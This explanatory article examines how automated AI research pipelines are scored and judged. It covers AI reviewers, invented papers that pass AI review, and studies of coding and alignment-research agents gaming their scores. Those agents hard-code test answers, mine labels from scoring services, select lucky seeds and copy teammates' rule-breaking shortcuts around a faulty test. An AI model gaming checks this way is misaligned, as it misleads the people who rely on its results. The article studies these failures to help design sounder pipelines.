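Sakana's own project on training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method, had a better rubric. The researchers foresaw that an agent might get good results by quietly reintroducing backpropagation, so they included a condition that ruled this out. Writing such a condition takes someone who knows how a result in the field could look good without achieving what it was supposed to.

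Detailed instructions can also hold an agent back. In the mathematics experiment, Codex followed its instructions so strictly that it never tuned the training settings after changing the algorithm, which limited its progress.

### What AI reviewers do well

A pipeline can apply an AI reviewer to any paper with a few model calls, because the reviewer needs no metric or expert's list of conditions. Lange and colleagues used a typical one. OpenAI's o4-mini model reviews the text in five separate calls, following the guidelines of a major conference, and a sixth call combines the reviews into a mark from 1 to 10.

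The most favourable evidence about AI reviewers comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a composite of the three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as the top-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of their criticisms concerned problems that no human reviewer had raised.

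These results are impressive, but they don't establish that an AI reviewer's mark is a good score for a pipeline. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, while the human reviews contained almost nine on average, so the AI reviewers had more reason to list only their strongest points. More importantly, journals had published all 82 papers. The study tested whether AI reviewers can write useful comments on serious research, but it didn't test whether they can tell serious research from research that only looks serious, which a pipeline's judge must be able to do.

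Kim and colleagues also found that AI reviewers resemble one another. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. They probably miss the same problems too, which limits what a panel can add. If the errors of any two reviewers have correlation $\rho$, averaging $M$ of them leaves a share

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}$$

of the original error variance. With a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers still leave two thirds of the variance, and a panel of any size leaves at least half. The 21% overlap isn't itself an estimate of $\rho$, which a designer would have to measure on papers of known quality.

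Agreement with human verdicts is a poor test of an AI reviewer, because human verdicts are so noisy that even a perfect reviewer would often disagree with them. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2014 and 2021. In each, two committees independently reviewed about 10% of the submissions, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

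AI and human ratings can differ more than two humans' ratings do. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) compared ratings of how relevant 280 papers were to a review. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.31 between the two human raters, −0.01 between one of them and ChatGPT, and 0.17 between the other and Claude. Both humans gave the top rating to 31 papers, and Claude gave it to only six of those. The study had only two human raters and one topic, and relevance is not the same as soundness. But an agent that built on the papers a model rated most relevant would have started from quite different literature than these two researchers would have chosen.

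### Papers with no experiments behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether papers can pass AI review with no research behind them. GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers with invented data and no real experiments, using six styles of presentation. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the papers, and their average overall score determined whether each paper was accepted.

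To set realistic thresholds, the team ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. The stricter threshold, a mark of 7, came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of 32%. Papers above the looser one, 6.67, had an estimated chance of at least 50% of being accepted by humans. Depending on the style, the panel accepted between 32% and 67% of the invented papers at the stricter threshold and between 49% and 82% at the looser one. The invented papers did at least as well as real submissions at the stricter threshold, so acceptance was no evidence that the experiments had taken place.

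At least one of the three reviewers, usually o3, raised a concern about research integrity in 31% to 52% of the papers. But o3 still gave an accepting mark to between a quarter and a half of the papers it had flagged. o4-mini flagged few papers, and in every style it gave accepting marks to at least half of the ones it flagged.

Telling the reviewers to look for fabrication did not fix this. On a mixed set of 50 real and 50 invented papers, that instruction raised the share of papers with at least one concern from 57% to 86%, but acceptance at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. When the team asked o3 only whether each paper was fabricated, without a review, it flagged 98% of the invented papers and 84% of the real ones. Concerns should therefore affect the decision. Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag.

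The widely quoted 82% is the highest of the twelve rates in the 2025 preprint, for the most successful style at the looser threshold. The abstract of the conference version, *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), says "up to 18%" instead, though it describes the same design and conclusions. None of the preprint's rates is close to 18%. Since 18 is 100 minus 82, the new abstract may give a rejection rate by mistake, or the team may have rerun the experiment. Neither abstract explains the change. The preprint's figure is better documented because it comes with the results for each style. The choice between the figures matters less than it seems, because even if the panel accepted 18% of invented papers and 32% of real ones, it would favour the real ones by a factor of less than two.

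BadScientist was a stress test in which the writing agent invented data on purpose, which ordinary pipelines do not set out to do. Its reviewers were also older models that saw only the paper, without code or logs. But in one way the test was easier on reviewers than a pipeline would be, because the writing agent never saw their scores. An agent that selects methods by review score can learn from hundreds of them.

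Drift is more likely to produce a real experiment with a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether automatic reviewers notice this kind of error by comparing their reviews of papers with and without planted flaws in the logic. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews.

AI judges also raise false alarms. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), in which Claude Code audited the BadScientist submission to a conference for AI-produced research, rated the risk as high. One reason was sound, since the submission kept all its results on an outside website. Another was wrong, because it claimed that GPT-5 and o3 did not exist in OpenAI's public service when both did by then. A person has to take the time to clear up each such error.

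### Do better results get better reviews?

Lange and colleagues ran 70 research campaigns, using 14 combinations of model and agent software on each of five tasks. Each campaign produced both a measured result and a paper that an AI reviewer marked, so they could compare the two scores directly. They ranked the campaigns within each task and found a correlation of 0.44 between measured performance and the reviewer's mark across all 70. The correlation was positive on four of the five tasks. It was strongest for hyperparameter optimisation (finding good settings for a learning algorithm) and close to zero for designing a learned optimiser.

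A correlation of 0.44 is useful but modest. If both scores followed a bell curve, choosing the campaign with the best review would give, on average, 44% of the gain from choosing by measured performance. A designer who has the measurement should therefore use it.

It's also unclear how much of the correlation reflects good judgement. The reviewer reads the results in the paper, so it may give higher marks to larger reported improvements, whether or not they are real. The reviewer was o4-mini, one of the models that BadScientist found had accepted papers they themselves had flagged. Lange and colleagues treat the mark only as a proxy for how reviewers would perceive a paper, and note that a system could overfit to it as to any other metric.

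### How judged terms outweigh the evidence

A pipeline can also add several scores together. Li writes the objective of systems like The AI Scientist as

$$J = \lambda_1 S_{\text{benchmark}} + \lambda_2 S_{\text{novelty}} + \lambda_3 S_{\text{paper}} + \lambda_4 S_{\text{review}} - \lambda_5\,\text{cost},$$

where the $\lambda$s are weights. The formula is schematic, and Li gives no values for them. Only the benchmark term depends directly on experimental results. The others reward an idea that seems new, a well-made paper and a good review, and Li warns that maximising the quality of the paper does not maximise truth.

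Suppose every term runs from 0 to 1, the benchmark has twice the weight of any other term, and two projects cost the same:

| Term | Weight | Careful project | Polished project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Novelty | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Paper | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Review | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **Total** | | **0.66** | **0.70** |

The polished project wins despite much weaker results. The three judged terms have a combined weight of 0.6 and tend to rise together, because the same confident write-up can improve all of them. The cost term can make this worse, since skipping a control experiment saves money.

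The weights can also mislead, because a term's effect on the ranking depends on how much it varies between candidates. Late in a search, the surviving methods may have almost the same benchmark result. If their benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 and their review scores one of 0.10, the review term moves the total five times as much as the benchmark term, despite having half the weight. A pipeline can therefore shift from selecting for results to selecting for presentation without anyone changing the formula.

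It's safer not to add the scores together. A designer can use the conduct rubric as a pass/fail check, rank the submissions that pass by measured results, and give the AI reviewer's comments to the agent or a person without using its score to decide anything. This works only if submissions that fail the check can't be selected. In Sakana's system, a program that fails its rubric can still become the starting point for later rounds if it runs correctly and has a higher score.

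### What an acceptance is worth

Where a judge has to decide, the important measure is the share of accepted work that is sound. That share depends on the quality of the submissions as well as on the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound work and 40% of unsound work, and 30% of submissions are sound. Out of 1,000 submissions, it accepts 270 of the 300 sound ones and 280 of the 700 unsound ones, so about 49% of the accepted work is sound.

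If drift lowers the share of sound submissions to 10%, then out of 1,000 submissions the same judge, with unchanged error rates, accepts 90 of the 100 sound ones and 360 of the 900 unsound ones. Only 20% of the submissions it accepts are then sound.

The calculation is simpler in odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a piece of work is sound by

$$\frac{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{unsound})} = \frac{0.90}{0.40} = 2.25.$$

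Odds of 3 to 7 become 0.96 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 4.

In this example the overall acceptance rate falls from 55% to 45%, which might alert someone. But drift toward methods that the judge overrates also makes the judge more likely to accept unsound work. If the judge came to accept 60% of unsound work, the acceptance rate would rise to 63%, while the share of accepted work that is sound would fall to 14%.

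Accepting more of the sound work helps very little. If 10% of submissions are sound and a judge accepts 40% of the unsound work, raising its acceptance of sound work from 90% to 100% would increase the sound share of accepted work only from 20% to 22%. For 90% of accepted work to be sound, a judge that accepts 90% of sound work could accept only about 1% of unsound work. Requiring approval from two judges that each accept 90% of sound work and 40% of unsound work would bring the share to 36% if their mistakes were independent, but the second judge would add nothing if both always made the same mistakes.

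A designer can estimate both rates by mixing work of known quality into what the judge reviews. The sound examples can be replicated results, and the unsound ones can be copies of them with a planted flaw, as in Dycke and Gurevych's test. If the judge accepts 40 of 100 unsound examples, its true acceptance rate for such work is probably between 30% and 50%. The designer needs to regularly replace the unsound examples with errors from the pipeline's recent output, because a judge that caught last year's mistakes may miss the ones its ratings have since encouraged.

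### Matching the score to the research

| Kind of research | Score to select by | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster or more accurate | Measured result, confirmed on a held-out test | Conduct rubric that fixes the test procedure |
| Proving a theorem | Proof-checking program | Expert check that the formal statement means what it should |
| Optimising a material or chemical process | Laboratory measurements and replication | Expert review of how the agent interprets them |
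| Answering a set question that has no single metric | Expert-written rubric, strict on conduct | Repeated grading, with people checking a sample |
| Choosing research questions or judging broad arguments | Human experts | AI reviewers' comments, without their marks |

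## What agents did when they searched for methods against a score

Measured results are the safest scores to select by, but agents can still exploit them. Three studies from 2026 recorded in detail what agents did when scored this way. In the first, Claude agents spent 800 hours on an open problem in AI alignment. In the second, the recitation study, the code shows how each agent earned its score. In the third, coding agents faced a test that no program could pass without cheating, and they could see how their teammates had handled it.

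### Performance gap recovered

The alignment problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels to learn from. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the setup at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do at best. Their measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

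$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 65% after training on the teacher's labels, its PGR is 0.25. The PGR would be 0 if the model only matched its teacher, 1 if it reached 80%, and negative if it did worse than its teacher.

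Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

PGR suits an automated search because a program can compute it without anyone reading a paper. But computing it requires the correct answers, which people supervising a much more capable system would not have. The search therefore has to find methods that still work when nobody can measure PGR.

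### Nine agents and 800 hours

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot responses. Each agent worked in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), posted findings to a shared forum and could download the others' code. The team removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, but an agent could send its predictions to a remote service any number of times and get back the PGR as its score.

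Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, had the researchers' code to build on and worked for many more hours. The 0.97 also comes from a test that the agents had queried throughout the search, so some of it is probably luck, but luck can't explain most of the gain. If the gap between teacher and ceiling were 20 percentage points, going from 0.23 to 0.97 would require raising accuracy by nearly 15 points.

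Several of the methods are simple enough to describe in a sentence or two:

- One trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, and then on all of them in smaller steps. Its PGR was 0.68.
- Another keeps the examples whose labels fit the student's own internal picture of the data, so that similar examples have the same label. It reached 0.75.
- "EM posterior" estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example, combines this with the student's own opinion and trains on the corrected labels. It then repeats the correction using the trained student, and reached 0.78.
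- A more elaborate method, with a PGR of 0.93, rewards the student for giving the same confident answer when the two responses swap places.

The first method relies only on the teacher's confidence. The others use the student's existing knowledge to work out which of the teacher's labels to trust. The researchers had expected some of the successful directions to fail. They also report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have.

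### Different starting points

Each of the nine agents began with a different and deliberately vague suggestion. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to change the weight given to different training examples. Wen and colleagues compared this team with a second team of nine that had no assigned directions. A Claude model sorted every idea into one of eleven families, and the researchers measured the team's diversity at each moment by its entropy,

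$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. The entropy is 0 if all nine agents work on the same family and about 3.2 bits if they all work on different ones.

Without assigned directions, the entropy soon collapsed as the agents concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with directions stayed diverse, improved faster and finished with a higher PGR. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the undirected team still reached almost three times the researchers' PGR of 0.23. Each condition had only one team, so the size of the advantage from assigned directions is uncertain.

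More detailed guidance made things worse. A fixed sequence of steps forced agents into full experiments before they had done a quick test of the underlying idea. A long list of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance was again heavily skewed toward self-training. Both observations come from development runs rather than a full-scale comparison.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports the same narrowing in leading agents, which start with diverse ideas but later fall back on adjusting settings and averaging several models. They also misjudge what is new. Claude Code, for example, repeatedly treated a standard way of lowering the learning rate during training as a creative breakthrough. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) interprets the narrowing as a form of Goodhart's law, because the edits that survive are those that reliably improve the score, even when the underlying system is no better.

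Runs can also get stuck at different scores. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) followed eight independent runs of one model on one task from the same starting state. Their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and the gaps remained wide after much more computing. A disappointing result from one run is therefore weak evidence that a problem is hard, and it is better to divide a computing budget among several runs from different starting points than to use it all on one long run.

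### The shortcuts, and why a cap barely helped

The agents also found ways to raise PGR without solving the problem. The researchers had not predicted any of them, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

Some shortcuts used patterns in the data. On mathematics problems, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. It ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On programming problems, an agent grouped the solutions by which model seemed to have written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs they were supposed to judge, which gave the answer without the teacher or the student.

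Other shortcuts used the scoring service. Agents trained the same method with many random seeds (the numbers that set the randomness in training) and kept the model with the best score. In an extreme case, an agent used that model to train the next generation and repeated the process, so the gains from luck accumulated. Agents also recovered some of the test labels from the scores. According to Anthropic, the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that relied on hacks.

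Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the shortcuts only when the limit was extremely tight, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still took the same shortcuts.

There are probably two reasons for this. First, some shortcuts need only one submission, because an agent can run a program or count the most common answers inside its own sandbox. Second, when a shortcut depends on repeated scoring, tightening the limit reduces the benefit only slowly. The best of 10 tries can still be expected to gain almost half as much from luck as the best of 1,000. A limit tight enough to remove this advantage would also deprive honest agents of the feedback they need.

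Some of these shortcuts would have been acceptable to a designer who only wanted correct answers. Choosing the most common answer is a standard way to improve a model's accuracy in mathematics, and running a program is the best way to find out whether it works. They count as reward hacking here because the study was about learning from a weak teacher, and an agent that ignores the teacher learns nothing about how to do this.

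### Which methods carried over

Testing on new data catches many shortcuts, but it did not catch all of these. Each of the study's datasets had a second test set, drawn from a different source or a different level of difficulty. In mathematics and programming, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the second set because it had the same patterns. For example, the most common answer to a competition problem tends to be right whichever competition the problem comes from.

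For that reason, the team had the agents search only on the chatbot task, which was harder to game, and kept mathematics and programming for checking the results. They then tested two of the best methods on those tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where the best human-tuned method reached about half that. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on programming. This second method relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much weaker for programs.

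The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method as EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original search, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning one. The trial therefore doesn't show that the method with a PGR of 0.97 fails at production scale.

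The trial also wasn't thorough. EM posterior needs the strong model to give usable judgments before training, and the team's simple way of eliciting them produced only a weak signal. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way would help, but they still conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets used to find them. Better transfer seems possible, since in Anthropic's August 2026 study of ten alignment failures, the best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

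The agents' methods were much better than the researchers' on the original task, usually better on related tasks, and no better in one attempt at production scale. Published machine-learning methods often show the same pattern when people try to apply them, and it can arise without misconduct. A search selects methods that work in its own setting, including those that depend on features of that setting that nobody thought of as special.

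### Reading the program behind a score

The recitation study is a good example of how to examine a result, because its researchers published the code from every experiment. On the visible test, Codex (running GPT-5.5) scored about ten times better than Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8). These are the final programs from that first study, and lower scores are better:

| Run | Score | Experiments | Lines of code | Verse numbers in the code |
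|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.088 | 13 | 202 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.085 | 12 | 292 | 0 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.062 | 13 | 341 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.006 | 30 | 456 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 0.010 | 16 | 387 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.005 | 22 | 486 | 41 |

Askarbekuly and colleagues found that after 13 experiments, about as many as Claude Code ran, Codex's scores were between 0.026 and 0.044, which put it ahead by a factor of about two. The rest of its lead came from later experiments, when both agents already had the same general algorithm. When an agent makes a long series of small gains after its main idea is in place, there is good reason to look at what the changes did.

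A reviewer can next look for constants that a general method would not need. Every verse in this dataset has a six-digit number, so a short script can count the distinct six-digit numbers in a program. The count needs no judge, and anyone can repeat it. It can overstate the problem because it includes legitimate constants, such as the number of the first verse in a chapter.

Someone then has to read the suspicious lines. One Codex program contained a rule that matched the garbled transcript of a single recording and returned its verse number. Another merged two verses only if certain words were missing, a condition that fitted one recording. But some fixed lists are sound. Certain chapters of the Quran open with one of fourteen combinations of letters, and a program can list them all because the set will never grow.

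The agents' own explanations were useful too. Claude Code refused to write rules for individual recordings and described its remaining errors as unwinnable. In the second study, both agents independently concluded that one training label was probably wrong and declined to fit it. A person checked the label after the runs and corrected it.

None of this reading shows how well a program works on new recordings, but the held-out results from the second study do:

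| Run | Visible score | Held-out score | Held-out score without the abstain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

The tenfold gap disappeared once the memorised verse numbers were gone. Codex still pushed its visible score much lower in two runs, but those last gains did not carry over to the new recordings, though they did no harm there. Its core method performed better and more consistently on those recordings than Claude Code's.

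By total score, however, Codex looks worse, with an average of 0.251 against 0.121 for Claude Code. The difference comes from one recording that the second Codex run wrongly accepted. The held-out set had only two recordings without any recitation, so wrongly accepting either one added a penalty of 0.5. Anyone comparing only the totals would have concluded that Codex's method transferred badly, which is what the researchers had predicted before the runs.

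The researchers changed four things at once. Using new recordings made memorising answers pointless, and removing the answers from the failure reports made it impossible. Telling the agents about the held-out set may have added little. A study that changed one thing at a time would show which change mattered.

In exploratory runs with another coding tool, Cursor, agents stopped after five to nine experiments, and their programs had by far the worst held-out results, averaging 0.273 without the abstain error. Across the four tools, those that ran more experiments generally did better on new recordings. A designer who responds to reward hacking by cutting the search short may therefore lose more from worse methods than from the hacking itself.

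### A colleague's accepted shortcut

In both of these studies, an agent could find a shortcut by itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when an agent sees that a teammate has already used one. Its 17 experiments included 20,111 submissions in total.

Every agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had the wrong expected answer, so a correct program failed it. The rules forbade agents to change the tests or write special cases for them. An agent that could not complete the task was instructed to stop and explain why. In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so only a program that broke the rules could be accepted.

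OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, broke the rule 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 33% of agents broke it in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 broke the rule, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

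After the first round, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted shortcut broke the rule, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Agents were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Shortcuts are probably easier to find in some problems, which would both put more shortcuts in the record and lead more agents to use one.

The better evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid decided what the record contained. These are the shares of agents that broke the rule:

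| Model | No accepted shortcut in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted example had a large effect on all three models, though the contrast was smaller for GPT-5.6 Luna than 94% against 4%. But Claude Opus 5.5 still reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted shortcut.

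A shortcut can spread even after a reviewer rejects it, because the record shows the next agent how to do it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 shortcuts, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the shortcut used one themselves. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before the record labelled the shortcut as accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents broke the rule when the record did not label the shortcut, compared with 82% when the record had already labelled it as accepted. A similar note inside the record had almost no effect.

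Rule-breaking carried over to new problems in some cases but not others. Agents that had seen an accepted shortcut and went on to a new problem in the same conversation broke the rule 70% of the time, against 32% for those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it broke the rule 39% of the time if the first agent had seen the shortcut and 32% if it had seen an empty record. Vaid also planted one rule-breaking agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents breaking the rule rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

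### Permission and a working example

Agents may copy a shortcut because they take the "accepted" label as permission, or because the record contains code that works. Vaid's results suggest that both matter. Changing the label on an identical shortcut changed how often agents copied it, and many agents cited the acceptance in their reasoning. But most agents also copied a shortcut labelled "rejected", which they are very unlikely to have taken as permission.

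An experiment with no code to copy helps separate the two. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put agents in teams where each member had a different task, again with one faulty test. A scripted teammate either said it had written in the expected answer, said it had left the test failing and reported it, or stayed silent. Agents cheated 62.9% of the time when the teammate was silent, 66.2% when it said it had cheated and 55.7% when it said it had reported the test.

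These averages are small partly because most of the seven models cheated at about the same rate whatever their teammate said. Two Claude models never cheated, and two other models nearly always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro varied more. It cheated 78% of the time with a silent teammate, 98% after the cheating message and 45% after the honest one. So a message alone can substantially raise or lower the cheating rate of a model that cheats only some of the time. The honest message had the larger average effect, which suggests it's worth putting reports of honest failure where other agents will read them.

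Vaid planted the first shortcut in most of the experiments, so they show how a shortcut spreads more clearly than how often one would appear in a working pipeline. Copying also depended heavily on the form of the planted code. Agents copied shortcuts written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied those written by the experimenter in only 11 of 84. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and only one Anthropic model took part. Vaid also has equity in a start-up that builds simulations of many agents working together.

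The most important limitation is that honest work could never succeed, whereas in ordinary research a good method can also earn a high score and appear in the record.

### When a shared shortcut takes over

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied cases where honest work could succeed. They trained small open models on coding tasks with a weak test until the models learned to pass it without solving the tasks. They then showed the resulting programs to other agents.

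Their analysis gives a simple condition for whether a shortcut spreads. Suppose a small share $x$ of the successful programs in the record are shortcuts, and each new agent reads $k$ of them. The chance that it sees a shortcut is about $kx$. Let $\theta$ be the chance that an agent that sees one shortcut submits one too, and $u$ the chance that an agent succeeds honestly when it sees none. For every $u$ honest successes, there are then about $kx\theta$ new shortcuts, so the share in the next round is roughly

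$$x' = R\,x, \qquad R = \frac{k\,\theta}{u}.$$

The shortcut spreads if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if below 1. With five examples in view and a 10% chance of copying, $R$ is about 0.6 on a task that agents solve honestly 80% of the time. On a task they solve honestly only 30% of the time, $R$ is about 1.7, and a shortcut that starts at 1% of the record would reach about 13% after five rounds. In Vaid's experiments $u$ was zero, so no honest successes diluted the shortcuts.

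Hu and colleagues found that, across all their tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the shortcuts as work passed from one group of agents to the next. But on hard tasks, several shortcuts outlasted the agents that introduced them. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the shortcut became more common, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. This is worrying because people tend to use research pipelines on hard problems.

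Shortcuts can also become more common without any copying. Hu and colleagues set up coordinating agents that assigned each task to one of four coders, based partly on the coders' record of passing the weak test. The coordinators were supposed to get tasks solved correctly at low cost, but several chose the shortcut-taking coder more often than an honest version of the same model. As a result, a larger share of the work came from the coder whose results were worth less, even though no agent changed its behaviour.

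How well a model resisted shortcuts varied between studies. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models that copied most, with rates of up to 85%, while GPT-5.5 at first copied less than 1% of the time. But Codex, running GPT-5.5, memorised up to 41 verse numbers in the recitation study. GPT-5.5 also took shortcuts in up to about 30% of the cases where its first attempt had failed and it could try again. Pipeline designers should therefore test the exact model and loop they plan to use, including what the agent does after a failure and after seeing other agents' work.

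Cutting off all sharing as a precaution would hurt the agents' results. Wen and colleagues tried three ways for agents to share findings and got the best results when every agent had a full local copy of what the others had learned. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Agents could then keep sharing, but many shortcuts would not be recorded as successes.

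## What changes when the ratings also train the model

Most of the agents described so far had fixed weights, so a new agent that saw none of their code or notes usually started without their drift toward high scores. An agent trained on its ratings carries what it has learned into every later project.

Suppose that in 10% of its projects, an agent tries several outcome measures and reports only the best one. A reviewer who notices can throw out the result, but the agent will keep doing this at about the same rate. If the developer then trains the agent on ratings that favour such reports, the share might rise to 30%, and throwing out all the earlier results would not bring it back down.

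Held-out tests are also less useful against a learned tendency. They expose a program that has memorised the visible answers, because the program stays the same when the data change. But an agent that has learned to look for the measure that makes its results look best can do the same with the new data. Good habits carry over in the same way, which is why developers train models on ratings.

### From a rating to a weight update

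One widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, such as four plans for one experiment.
2. A judge rates each attempt. Suppose the ratings are 8, 6, 6 and 4.
3. The algorithm turns each rating $r_i$ into an "advantage", which compares it with the rest of the group. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) gives the formula $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Here the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.
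4. The algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of each attempt. It then moves all the weights slightly, making attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i).$$

5. The model attempts the next tasks with its new weights.

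In the formula, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size, $G$ for the number of attempts and $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ for the probability that the model writes attempt $o_i$. Practical versions also limit how much one update can change the model.

Adding two points to every rating doesn't change the advantages. Neither does shrinking the gaps between ratings proportionally, so ratings of 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9 produce the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4. Late in training, when all the plans are about equally sound, a judge's slight preference for one phrasing can influence the model as much as a large difference in quality did earlier.

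The advantage also applies to the whole attempt. If the plan rated 8 had a good control experiment and a boastful introduction, the update makes both more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this effect with the Price equation, the covariance rule that also governs how a pipeline's mix of methods changes. In a simple version, if $z$ is 1 for attempts with some trait and 0 for the others, the trait's share changes by about

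$$\Delta\bar z \approx \eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(A, z),$$

where $\eta$ now measures how strongly one update shifts the probabilities.

Suppose a judge correctly marks eight of 16 attempts as right and the other eight as wrong. Six of the right ones and two of the wrong ones have a confident tone. The covariance is 0.25, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the share of confident attempts rises from 50% to about 52.5%. The judge makes no mistakes and never considers tone, but the training still makes the model sound more confident. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO.

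### Training on research scores

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write research plans, with rubric scores as the reward. The model is instructed to explain how it would carry out each step and why, and to account for confounders (other factors that could explain a result). It must not praise its own plan or claim to have run experiments. One version of the prompt includes the rubric and instructs the model to cover every item without mentioning the items directly.

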